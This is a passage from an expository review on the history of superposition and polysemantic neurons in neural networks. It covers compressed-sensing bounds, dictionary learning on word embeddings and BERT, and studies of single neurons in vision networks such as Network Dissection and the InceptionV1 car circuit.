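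An older tradition predicted dedicated neurons. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed what became known as the single-neuron doctrine, which holds that the senses represent the world with as few active neurons as possible, and that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Its caricature is the "grandmother cell", which responds only to one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recall that the term began as a joke. They also describe the later "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress but turned out to respond to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow too. That counts against the strictest form of the doctrine, but because the actresses appeared in the same series, the cell may have represented a single, broader concept.

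There were also reasons to expect dedicated neurons that did not depend on brain recordings. Elhage and colleagues mention the brain's energy budget, which favours codes with few active cells, but this reason does not carry over to ordinary artificial networks, whose training rarely penalises activity. Artificial networks do, however, apply their nonlinear function only at neurons, so a feature that needs this function benefits from having its own neuron. The privileged basis was a further reason, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 seemed to confirm these last two reasons. A forecaster in 2019 therefore had serious theory on both sides, and evidence from the most closely studied networks seemed to favour dedicated neurons at least as much as superposition.

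### From what is possible to what training does

The theorems of compressed sensing show that good codes exist, but they concern codes that an engineer designs. A neural network instead gets its weights from gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on training data. Shi and colleagues stress that training is not guaranteed to find any of the formal constructions.

A recent dispute, which they review, shows that this gap is real. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it computed more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the experiment's target included an extra mixture of the features. When they removed the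 mixture, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the other half, as if each neuron could handle only one. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes ignored features more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and used each neuron for ten to twelve features.

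A forecast based only on what is possible would have been wrong for the clean task with squared error. In other settings, squared error leads to sharing, as it did in the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. The outcome depends on the task and the training objective, and in 2019 researchers could learn it only by experiment.

Another objection is that the next layer of a network can do less to decode the features than the solver described above. The solver works through many steps, but the layer gets one pass, in which it can only form weighted sums and apply its nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues accordingly describe their toy model as solving a problem similar to compressed sensing by weaker means. Garg and colleagues have now worked out part of how many more neurons this requires. If one fixed set of weighted sums has to recover every feature to within a small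 error, for every possible combination of k active features, the number of neurons required grows almost as fast as k². For n features, about k² log n neurons are enough, and the minimum is not much lower. With 10,000 features and ten active, k² log n is about 920, compared with 69 for the solver, both before constants. Adding a threshold and a nonlinear function to each weighted sum doesn't help much.

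That result covers the worst combinations, in which all the interference points the same way. Typical inputs produce much less net interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a single layer that only has to determine which of n features are active. With d neurons, it can handle about √d active features if it must never fail, or about d/log n if the active features are random and rare failures are allowed. For 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, these limits are about 32 and 109, again ignoring constant factors.

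According to a related result in *The Ball and the Box* (2026), about 8k log n neurons are enough for a single pass with random directions when k and n are large. With k at 10 and n at 10,000, that is 737 neurons. The random interference on an inactive feature then has a typical size of √(10/737), or 0.12, while an active feature reads about 1. If the layer counts everything above 0.5 as active, interference causes a mistake only when it exceeds four times its typical size. This happens in fewer than one reading in 100,000 or, across 10,000 features, roughly once every ten inputs.

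The need for a solver was therefore a weaker objection than it must have seemed, and refuting it did not require new mathematics. The proof by Ivanitskiy and colleagues for random inputs is short and rests on Bernstein's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random quantities that dates from the 1920s. A mathematician who had asked the question in 2010 could have answered it. This result meets the standard of inference better than anything else in the theory, although the proof still takes a good code as given.

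A further limit applies to layers that compute new features, as layers of neurons do, rather than only storing old ones. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that must determine which pairs of features occur together. A layer that only represents the answers needs a width that grows with the logarithm of their number, but an architecture that can compute them for every task of this type needs a width that grows roughly with the square root. The number of features per layer can then rise with about the square of its width, which is still far more than one per neuron but far below exponential. The exponential figure that appeared in *Zoom In* therefore overstated what a layer of neurons is likely to compute.

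### Finding directions that nobody chose

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. Researchers who study a trained network must first find them by dictionary learning, and the difficulty of doing so is relevant to the claim about the resources required.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write that AI safety researchers "imported" compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics. They present this as a model for interpretability research. By their account, less than a year passed between the toy models of 2022 and the wide use of sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. If so, a lack of mathematics did not hold the field back, since Olshausen and Field's method was by then 26 years old. Greenspan and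 colleagues also list problems that the imported methods left unsolved. Different sparse autoencoders can produce different dictionaries for the same network, and nothing guarantees that the directions they find are the ones the network uses.

Theory now explains some of this. Cui and colleagues (2025), cited by Shi and colleagues, analysed the best solutions a sparse autoencoder can reach and found that they match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more hopeful theorem, based on the assumptions of compressed sensing. If the inputs explore enough combinations of features, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input perfectly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The true dictionary can therefore be recognised by its sparser descriptions, but it must first be found.

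In 2015, Andreas Tillmann published a proof that finding the sparsest dictionary for a set of data is intractable in general, and that even approximate solutions are hard to find. Greenspan and colleagues cite his paper as their reference for dictionary learning. In 2019, his result would have given a planner some reason to doubt that "unfolding" a network would be easy. It was weak evidence about any particular network, though, because the proof concerns worst-case data, and engineers had been learning useful dictionaries from images for two decades.

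## Word embeddings as sums of word senses

The theorems left open whether training would produce an overlapping code. Some of the earliest evidence that it does came from word embeddings, the vectors that programs learn for words from large amounts of text. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. They also found about 2,000 shared elements of meaning in embeddings with only 300 dimensions. The preprint appeared in January 2016 and the journal version in 2018. Elhage and colleagues later called this work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they knew of.

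### Why the senses add up

The word "tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora and colleagues imagined labelling every "tie" in a body of text by hand as tie1, tie2 or tie3, then training a separate embedding for each. They claimed that the ordinary embedding would be close to a weighted sum of these, with no negative weights:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie1) + α₂v(tie2) + α₃v(tie3)

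This was not obvious, because the usual training methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, depend on word counts in a highly nonlinear way. Arora and colleagues derived the claim from a simple model of how text arises. In this model, each point in a text has a topic, represented by a vector c. The model then draws a few words, each with probability proportional to exp(c · v), where v is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as c are therefore much more likely. For example, when c points towards clothing, both "shirt" and "tie" become likely.

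The model can also be used in reverse, to infer the topic from the surrounding words and a word's vector from the topic. If topic vectors follow a normal distribution, a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors of the words around it, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every word. For "tie", this average combines the average over its garment contexts and the average over its match contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If 60% of uses mean the garment and 40% the match, v(tie) is about 0.6 v(tie1) + 0.4 v(tie2).

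"Tie" has a single vector because its senses share a spelling. They would be averaged in the same way even in 10,000 dimensions, so this explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of space. Nothing comparable forces cars and dogs to share a neuron. Taken alone, the formula describes superposition only in Smolensky's older sense of adding representations together.

To test the formula, Arora and colleagues picked random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the text. They trained vectors for the invented words and compared them with the predicted sums using the cosine, which is the overlap of two vectors scaled to unit length. With ten pairs, the average cosine for GloVe was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which merged about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

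The fit was weaker for real ambiguous words. Arora and colleagues built a vector for each sense of a word from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, then compared the word's embedding with the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the training method. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the closest weighted sum of three random sense vectors, so the senses explain much of the embedding. But a cosine of 0.72 leaves nearly half of the embedding's squared length unexplained.

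### Two thousand atoms in 300 dimensions

The formula alone is not enough to find the senses of "tie", because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring different words to share directions, so the garment sense of "tie" should use the same direction as "shoe" and "jacket". They applied dictionary learning to the whole vocabulary at once, looking for m directions such that each word's vector is close to a sum of at most k of them. The algorithm alternates between choosing the best few directions for each word and adjusting the directions to reduce the total squared error. They called the resulting directions "atoms of discourse".

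The best settings were about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. When more than five were allowed, the extra atoms mostly had weights too small to tell from noise. Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm from several random starts to estimate the number of atoms. When they combined two of the resulting dictionaries and merged the duplicates, the number of atoms stayed about the same, so the runs had largely found the same directions. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

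For "tie", the algorithm chose these five:

| Words nearest to the atom | Apparent sense of "tie" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Garment |
| season, teams, winning | Sports fixture |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | Possibly a fastener for cables |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | None |

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes, as the opera singer atom is here. Two of the atoms concern sport, and none clearly represents fastening. The atoms are also too coarse to match dictionary senses one for one, since WordNet lists far more senses than the 2,000 atoms.

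The 2,000 atoms share 300 dimensions, or nearly seven atoms per dimension, which is superposition in the modern sense if the atoms are real features. With five atoms active, the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) gives about 30 as the number of dimensions needed, before its constant factor, so the embeddings had ample room.

Dictionary learning returns as many directions, or atoms, as the researcher requests. Arora and colleagues note that their method becomes ordinary clustering if each word may use only one atom. Sorting points on a plane into ten clusters doesn't prove that the plane represents ten features. The agreement between runs makes the atoms less arbitrary, but clusters can also be stable across runs. Human judges have to decide whether the atoms correspond to meanings.

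### Tests against human judgement

Arora and colleagues devised a test they called the police lineup, which used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total. College students described each sense with eight related words. The algorithm received one ambiguous word and 20 of these lists, and had to pick out the lists that described that word's senses from those that described senses of other words. For "bat", one correct list includes "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave", and another includes "hitting", "ball" and "cricket".

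When the algorithm chose four lists per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would be correct about 18% of the time. Graduate students in science and engineering took the same test, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers with seven to ten years of English. Because the atoms are so coarse, the scoring also compared each list with the word's complete vector, so the result doesn't measure the atoms alone.

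The method roughly matched its competitors on two older tests. In the first, a program rates how similar two words are in the sentences where they appear, for about 2,000 pairs. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.652 with human ratings, compared with 0.622 for ordinary word2vec vectors and 0.657 for the best competitor, which trained separate vectors for each sense. In the second, a program sorts about 40 passages containing the same word by the word's sense. The method did better than earlier ones on one of the two standard measures and worse on the other.

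Arora and colleagues wanted to show that ordinary embeddings already contained the word senses, and competitive scores were enough for that. An auditor, however, could not accept a method that misses a quarter of the senses.

### Goh's thought vectors

Later in 2016, Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other networks in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, a blog post that cites Arora and colleagues. He studied networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a fairly short vector and a decoder turns that vector into an output. Geoffrey Hinton had named these "thought vectors". Researchers already knew that some directions in the space of these vectors had meanings. For example, adding the average vector of several smiling faces to the vector of another face makes the decoder draw that face with a smile.

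Goh conjectured that the whole vector is a sparse sum of such directions, and that there could be far more of these directions than dimensions. To find the directions, he ran a network's training data through the encoder and applied dictionary learning to the resulting vectors, without retraining the network.

In a network trained on photographs of faces, Goh found atoms for head angle, facial hair, lighting, expression and face shape. He also tried NeuralTalk2, which writes captions for photographs. Its decoder left some Lego figures out of the caption for a picture of computer equipment. Goh's decomposition of the vector included a "keyboard" atom and a "skateboarder" atom, so the encoder had detected the figures but represented them as skateboarders. An auditor would want this kind of information because the network's output does not reveal it.

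Goh presented selected examples but no overall score, and some results puzzled him. One atom seemed to make captions give the number of objects, up to four, but it also changed aeroplanes to knives in the captions.

The NeuralTalk2 experiment is especially relevant because it used neurons. Goh noted that he took its vectors after an activation function that made all their values positive, so these values are neuron activations, with a privileged basis. By 2016, Goh had therefore used dictionary learning to find meaningful combinations of neurons. But he did not examine the neurons one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were polysemantic. At the end of the post, he raised three questions that anyone planning to study networks neuron by neuron needed answered: whether the sparse structure depends on particular activation functions, whether it exists at every level of a network,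 and whether sparse coding is the true model or an approximation.

*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) cites the post and applies its approach to whole sentences. The paper tries both sparse coding on finished embeddings and constraints that make embeddings sparse during training. These correspond closely to the two possible remedies that *Zoom In* described in 2020. The 2018 paper also warns that embeddings that start out dense are less likely to be easy to disentangle afterwards.

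Goh co-wrote *Zoom In*, so at least one member of the team had known the idea for more than three years. Yet Olah and colleagues refer to research on disentangling representations when they discuss how to resolve polysemantic neurons, and do not mention dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues, who include Olah, later described the work on embeddings and the study of polysemantic neurons as parallel developments. In their account, the superposition hypothesis for circuits came from studying neurons and thinking that the activity of other neurons could determine what a polysemantic neuron means. Goh's authorship shows that the idea was available to the team, but not how much weight they gave it.

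### Other decompositions, from words to transformers

Arora and colleagues drew on an earlier decomposition in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015), which turned 300-dimensional word vectors into vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of them zero. Faruqui and colleagues wanted better inputs for language software, and their average score across all tasks and types of embedding rose by 4.2 points. They chose a length of 3,000 because it gave good results on a test of word similarity, so 3,000 is not an estimate of how many features the embeddings contained.

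Faruqui and colleagues also used three human judges to test whether the new axes were easier to understand. Each question showed four words that scored high on one axis and an intruder that scored low. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The judges found the intruder 57% of the time for the original axes and 71% for the sparse ones. Guessing would give 20%, so the judges did fairly well even on the original axes. This is probably because embeddings place related words close together, so the top words along almost any direction have something in common. The same could be true of neurons, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron's axis is a feature.

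*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provided stronger evidence. Bruno Olshausen, who co-invented sparse coding for images, was a co-author. The team learned more than 880 directions from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and could identify a meaning for more than 90% of them. The vector for "apple" contained directions for technology, fruit, dessert and living organisms. The directions could also be used to change a vector's meaning. When the team added a multiple of the "female" direction to "king", the nearest word was "queen", and when they added "vehicle" to "hospital", it was "ambulance".

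Zhang and colleagues also mention that Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2018. Researchers later applied dictionary learning to the internal activations of language models, as in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which compares it with single neurons.

By March 2021, researchers had applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers that represents each word in context by 768 numbers. Because each layer adds its results to what it receives, they learned one dictionary for all the layers. One of its directions, number 30, came to represent "left" in the sense of departing. Before the first layer, it responded equally to all uses of "left". By the fourth layer,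 its strongest responses were all to the verb.

Yun and colleagues checked this on sentences in which people had labelled the parts of speech. A simple classifier using only the activation of direction 30 recognised the verb with an F-score of 96.5%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A version of BERT given extra training on parts of speech scored 96.3%. Other directions represented less obvious patterns. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", and another to repeated text, whatever the text was.

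### From embeddings to neurons

The work on embeddings supported the claim about cause better than any theorem could, because it described vectors that training had produced. Researchers could describe each one as a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a set with more directions than the space had dimensions. This work was therefore a precedent for explaining polysemantic neurons in the same way in 2020.

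But researchers didn't expect the individual axes of a word embedding to mean anything. Zhang and colleagues described this lack of meaning as a familiar difficulty, and Yun and colleagues reported that BERT's 768 numbers lacked meaning too. BERT's numbers are also sums passed from layer to layer rather than neuron outputs taken immediately after an activation function, so neither study tested the neurons that Olah planned to inspect.

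In 2019, a planner could reasonably have believed that neurons behave differently from embeddings, because only neurons have a privileged basis and InceptionV1's curve detectors seemed to align with it. It was equally reasonable to argue that neurons, like embeddings, have too few dimensions for the features they represent, citing the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Results from embeddings could not settle whether the privileged basis or the shortage of dimensions had the stronger effect.

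It might have helped to apply dictionary learning to a layer of neurons and ask judges whether the new directions were easier to understand than the neurons. Everything this experiment needed existed by 2019, including the judging method of Faruqui and colleagues. Yun and colleagues trained their dictionary in about two days on a single gaming graphics card, so computing power was not an obstacle. Goh's closing questions had given a reason to try. A clear win for the new directions would have been a reason not to treat neurons as the units of explanation. It would not have proved that there were more features than neurons, because a code that was merely rotated relative to the neurons could have produced the same result.

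Planners could not tell from the embeddings how many neurons in a language model would be polysemantic. They had more reason for optimism than alarm about how much work interpretation would take, because dictionary learning required little computation and most of the directions it found were easy to name. But the embedding researchers needed only enough good directions to illustrate what a vector contained or to improve a score. They could leave a tenth of the directions unexplained, whereas an auditor who did so would not know whether a dangerous feature was among them.

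## Single neurons in vision networks

Image classifiers offered a more direct test than embeddings, because their neurons form a privileged basis and their inputs are pictures that people can inspect. Between 2013 and early 2020, researchers published evidence for and against the view that each neuron represents one feature. Most of it came from convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image and so produces a grid of activations instead of one number. Some papers call such a neuron a unit or a filter.

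### Are neurons better than random directions?

The usual way to learn what a neuron represents was to collect the images that activated it most and look for something they shared. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, objected that this assumes the neurons' axes are special. To check, they applied the same procedure to random directions. They gave every neuron in a layer a random weight, computed the weighted sum of the activations for each image, and looked at the images with the highest sums. They did this for a handwritten-digit classifier and for AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier.

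In both networks, the top images for a random direction shared visible properties, as they did for a neuron. In the digit network, one neuron responded most to diagonal straight strokes, and one random direction to loops at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between single high-level neurons and random mixtures of them.

A planner who believed this in 2019 would have had little reason to inspect neurons one by one. But the result was not evidence of superposition, because a network with only as many features as neurons can also represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Szegedy and colleagues also judged rows of images by eye and did not count how often a row made sense. The highest-scoring images along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, as the top words along the axes of word embeddings do. Such resemblance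 is especially likely when the images show only ten different digits.

In *Object detectors emerge in deep scene CNNs* (2015), Bolei Zhou and colleagues studied a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. Human judges found that single neurons acted as object detectors, including one for table lamps, even though the training labels named only places.

Two years later, in *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed new raters 15 images for each neuron, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters confirmed the earlier human description for 194 of 256 neurons, or 76%. A neuron with several meanings could pass this test, since the phrase could describe most of its patches even if a third showed something unrelated.

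Bau and colleagues also built an automatic test for neurons that detect a concept. They assembled a large set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions and marked the image regions above that level. They scored the neuron against each concept by intersection over union, which is the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap divided by the total area that either covers. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

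This allowed them to repeat the comparison with random directions and count the results. They randomly rotated the axes of the 256-neuron layer and treated each new axis as a neuron. The rotation preserved all the information, but the number of different concepts that the axes matched fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The longer paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reported a significant drop for a second network, and found that single neurons matched most concepts better than the best rotated axes did.

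The rotation test was good evidence that the neurons' axes are special, and it outweighs the earlier comparison by eye, but it did not show that each neuron has one meaning. A random axis in 256 dimensions draws on all 256 neurons, with a typical weight of 1/16 each, so it mixes together everything the layer represents. Even a neuron with three unrelated meanings would be far easier to label than such an axis. A fair test would compare each neuron with the best available direction, but the rotation test did not include a search for one.

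Bau and colleagues also noted that one neuron might detect several concepts, but their scoring kept only the top-ranked label and so hid any others. The threshold of 0.04 was low because each neuron marked only 0.5% of the labelled area, which limited even a perfect detector's score. For example, if lamps cover 5% of the area, a perfect lamp detector scores 0.5/5, or 0.1. If half of what the neuron marks is something else, it scores 0.25/5.25, or about 0.048, and still counts as a lamp detector. The 2017 paper's examples include a neuron in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, that responded to horses and dogs, and one that responded to white ellipsoids and jets.

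The circuits programme instead examined a few neurons very thoroughly. Olah and colleagues described a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron covering a different orientation. When the researchers slowly rotated an image, one neuron's response faded while its neighbour's grew. They could read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights leading into these neurons, and they found that neurons in later layers used the output to detect circles and spirals. The team found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model it examined carefully. Few claims about a neuron had as much support, but the team had picked these neurons because they were good examples, and many of the smaller weights leading into them remained unexplained.

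### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron can respond to varied images and still have one meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of the output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop seen from the car park. The paper calls these the neuron's facets. Earlier visualization methods generated a single artificial image that strongly activated the neuron, and this image often mixed facets oddly.

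Nguyen and colleagues generated a separate image for each facet. For a hidden neuron in a variant of AlexNet, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most, sorted them into ten clusters and averaged 15 images from each. Starting from each average, they adjusted the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. The images generated for an output neuron mostly showed versions of one thing, such as peppers of different colours. The images for neurons in the two hidden layers just before the output, which have 4,096 neurons each, were stranger.

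One neuron there responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. The procedure produced much the same picture from every starting cluster, and the picture resembled a turtle with goggles. An underwater theme would explain the turtles and divers but not the trucks. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether the neuron responded to a round outline like that of goggles, represented a mixture of concepts, or formed part of a distributed code. They tried two methods for highlighting the pixels that caused the response, but neither resolved the question. They said they had picked their examples by hand.

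*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites the supplement to this paper as a source for polysemanticity, alongside work by Olah. A reader in 2016 would have found the supplement less definite than this citation suggests, because it presented several possible explanations and concluded that researchers knew little about what these neurons did.

The evidence became much clearer in 2017, when *Feature Visualization* discussed 4e:55, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Artificial images generated to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The procedure adds only what raises the activation, so these images show what causes the neuron to respond. Olah and colleagues could therefore rule out the possibility that it was responding to some subtle property common to cats and cars. The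 experiments on the turtle neuron had not ruled out a shared property of this kind.

The claim about existence was therefore secure more than two years before the circuits programme published its plan. *Feature Visualization* also warned that optimisation usually produces a single extreme example, which may show only one facet of what a neuron represents. Searching many real images can find more varied examples, including some that activate the neuron less strongly.

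### Concepts spread over several neurons

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked how many neurons it takes to represent one concept. A layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene, so they inferred that the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of neurons.

To measure this, they used the labelled images from *Network Dissection* and mainly studied AlexNet. For each concept, they trained a set of weights, one per neuron, so that the weighted sum of the activations would outline the concept in an image. They trained a second set to decide whether the image contained the concept. They then compared each combination with the best single neuron on held-out images. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well, and the raters' verdicts from *Network Dissection*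 on the scene-trained AlexNet.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with a confirmed description | Concepts outlined at least as well by a combination | Concepts recognised at least as well by a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 49% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 76% | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Both results can hold for the same kind of layer, because a neuron may respond clearly to some dogs and miss others. In layer 5, about three quarters of the neurons had a description that raters accepted, and for about three quarters of concepts, a combination of neurons outlined the concept at least as well as any single neuron. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single neuron for a concept often marked nothing in images that contained it, because its activation stayed below the threshold. Pictures of a neuron's strongest responses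 don't show these misses. The figures for outlining fall with depth, partly because of small objects and concepts with few training images, for which the learned weights were unreliable.

The number of neurons needed depended on the concept and the task. In layer 5, outlining worked best with about 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognising most kinds of concept took up to about 50 neurons.

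A composed code, such as Thorpe's eight neurons for colours and shapes, would also produce these results, so none of them shows superposition. The network may represent a dog as a combination of fur, snout and ears. The learned weights for "dog" were very close to those for "cat" (cosine 0.81) and "horse" (0.73), as one would expect if animals share parts. Fong and Vedaldi also found a neuron in layer 5 that was active for sheep, horses and cows, which they interpreted as a detector for the torsos of farm animals.

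Fong and Vedaldi tested how well a layer of 256 neurons could outline 682 concepts in images, and any 682 directions in 256 dimensions overlap to some extent. This doesn't establish superposition either, because people chose the concepts. If the network represents them all as sums of 200 more basic parts, it needs no superposition. Two years later, *Zoom In* argued that networks have too few neurons for their features, and that unrelated features can safely share neurons if they rarely occur together. Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument included only the first point.

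### Whether selective neurons matter

Even if many neurons have clear meanings, the network may not depend on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by removing neurons, which they did by fixing a neuron's activation at zero. They measured how strongly each neuron preferred one class of image with the index

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

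where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_other is its average activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes). In the digit network, a neuron's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the neuron (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective neurons tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

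This suggested that studying only the neurons that were easy to understand could leave out parts of the network that mattered as much or more. But the index is a poor test of whether a neuron has one meaning, because it measures preference for classes. A perfect curve detector scores near 0 because it responds to curves in images of many classes, while a polysemantic neuron can score near 1. For example, if a neuron has an average activation of 1 for ten of ImageNet's classes, some of them cats and some of them cars, and 0 for the other 990, then μ_other is 9/999, or 0.009, and the index is 0.98. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined selectivity for features.

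They also trained 200 networks with the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that performed worst. This result fits superposition, in which a neuron may carry only a small part of each feature, and duplication of features equally well.

By March 2020, results on selectivity conflicted. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, describes other work in which removing many neurons in succession suggested that selectivity was beneficial after all. Leavitt and Morcos argued that removal can show only whether a trained network uses selective neurons, not whether it had to learn them, so they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), published that October, took their results as proof that networks do not need class selectivity,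 and suggested that studying it in single neurons might be a "red herring". This was a reason to doubt that class-selective neurons explain a network's performance, but it did not settle how many features a neuron represents.

### The car circuit

Until 2020, researchers mostly studied what neurons respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also followed the weights from layer to layer, and one of the circuits they traced is directly relevant to why some neurons are polysemantic.

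The circuit runs through mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, where one neuron detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window features excite it when they appear at the top of the patch of image it covers, and wheel features excite it when they appear at the bottom. The network thus combines the parts of a car into one clean signal.

The car neuron excites a number of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. From that layer on, the network has no neuron devoted to cars, and the information about cars is spread across the dog neurons. The next layer could easily have had its own car neuron, with a strong weight from the earlier one.

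This circuit had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs. That rules out two explanations that would remain open if a researcher had found only the mixed neuron. One is that the network never learned to tell cars and dogs apart properly, and the other is that the computations that detect them were so entangled that the network could hardly avoid a mixed neuron. Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and proposed that sharing lets the network save neurons for more important tasks.

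InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs because ImageNet requires a network to distinguish more than a hundred breeds. Most of these neurons would otherwise be inactive when the picture shows a car, so they could plausibly represent car features too.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sharing could work. Suppose 16 neurons each represent one feature of dogs, and a car raises the activation of all 16 by 0.25. A later neuron that detects cars multiplies each activation by 0.25 and adds the results. A car then gives 16 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1, while a single dog feature at full strength gives only 0.25. If the later neuron subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero, it responds to the car and ignores up to two dog features. The neurons that read the dog features must also ignore activations of 0.25 or less. The 16 neurons then represent 17 features. The scheme fails if four dog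 features are fully active at once, because their weighted sum is also 1 and the later neuron can't distinguish them from a car.

Olah and colleagues argued from geometry that later layers can recover the separate features, but they did not report how accurately InceptionV1 does this. They also did not know how many features the layer represents. If the 16 neurons in the example carried only 15 dog features and the car feature, they would have a dimension for every feature, and a lack of space would not explain why the network spread the car feature across them. The circuit made superposition more likely by ruling out some other explanations, but the mixing could still have been accidental or unnecessary.

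One rival explanation for mixed neurons had been in print since 2017. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, significantly reduced the number of concepts that matched single neurons. They suspected that it lets a network easily rotate its axes during training. Such rotation would produce mixed neurons even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Morcos and colleagues later found that neurons in networks with batch normalisation were less class-selective, and that each carried more information about several classes.

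Bau and colleagues had also run an experiment close to the one needed to test the shortage explanation. They took a version of AlexNet with 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer and tripled the number to 768. The wider layer had detectors for many more concepts, but the network classified scenes no more accurately. At 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, the number of concepts did not rise significantly further. They suggested that AlexNet might be able to separate only a limited number of concepts, or that only a limited number might be useful for classifying scenes.

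The initial gain in detected concepts is what one would expect if the network had previously had too few neurons. It is weak evidence, because the wider network also lacked AlexNet's later layers, and the number of detected concepts can rise while individual neurons remain just as mixed. Still, a researcher before 2020 could have built on this experiment to test whether larger networks have cleaner neurons, by inspecting a sample of neurons at each width and recording how many responded to unrelated things.

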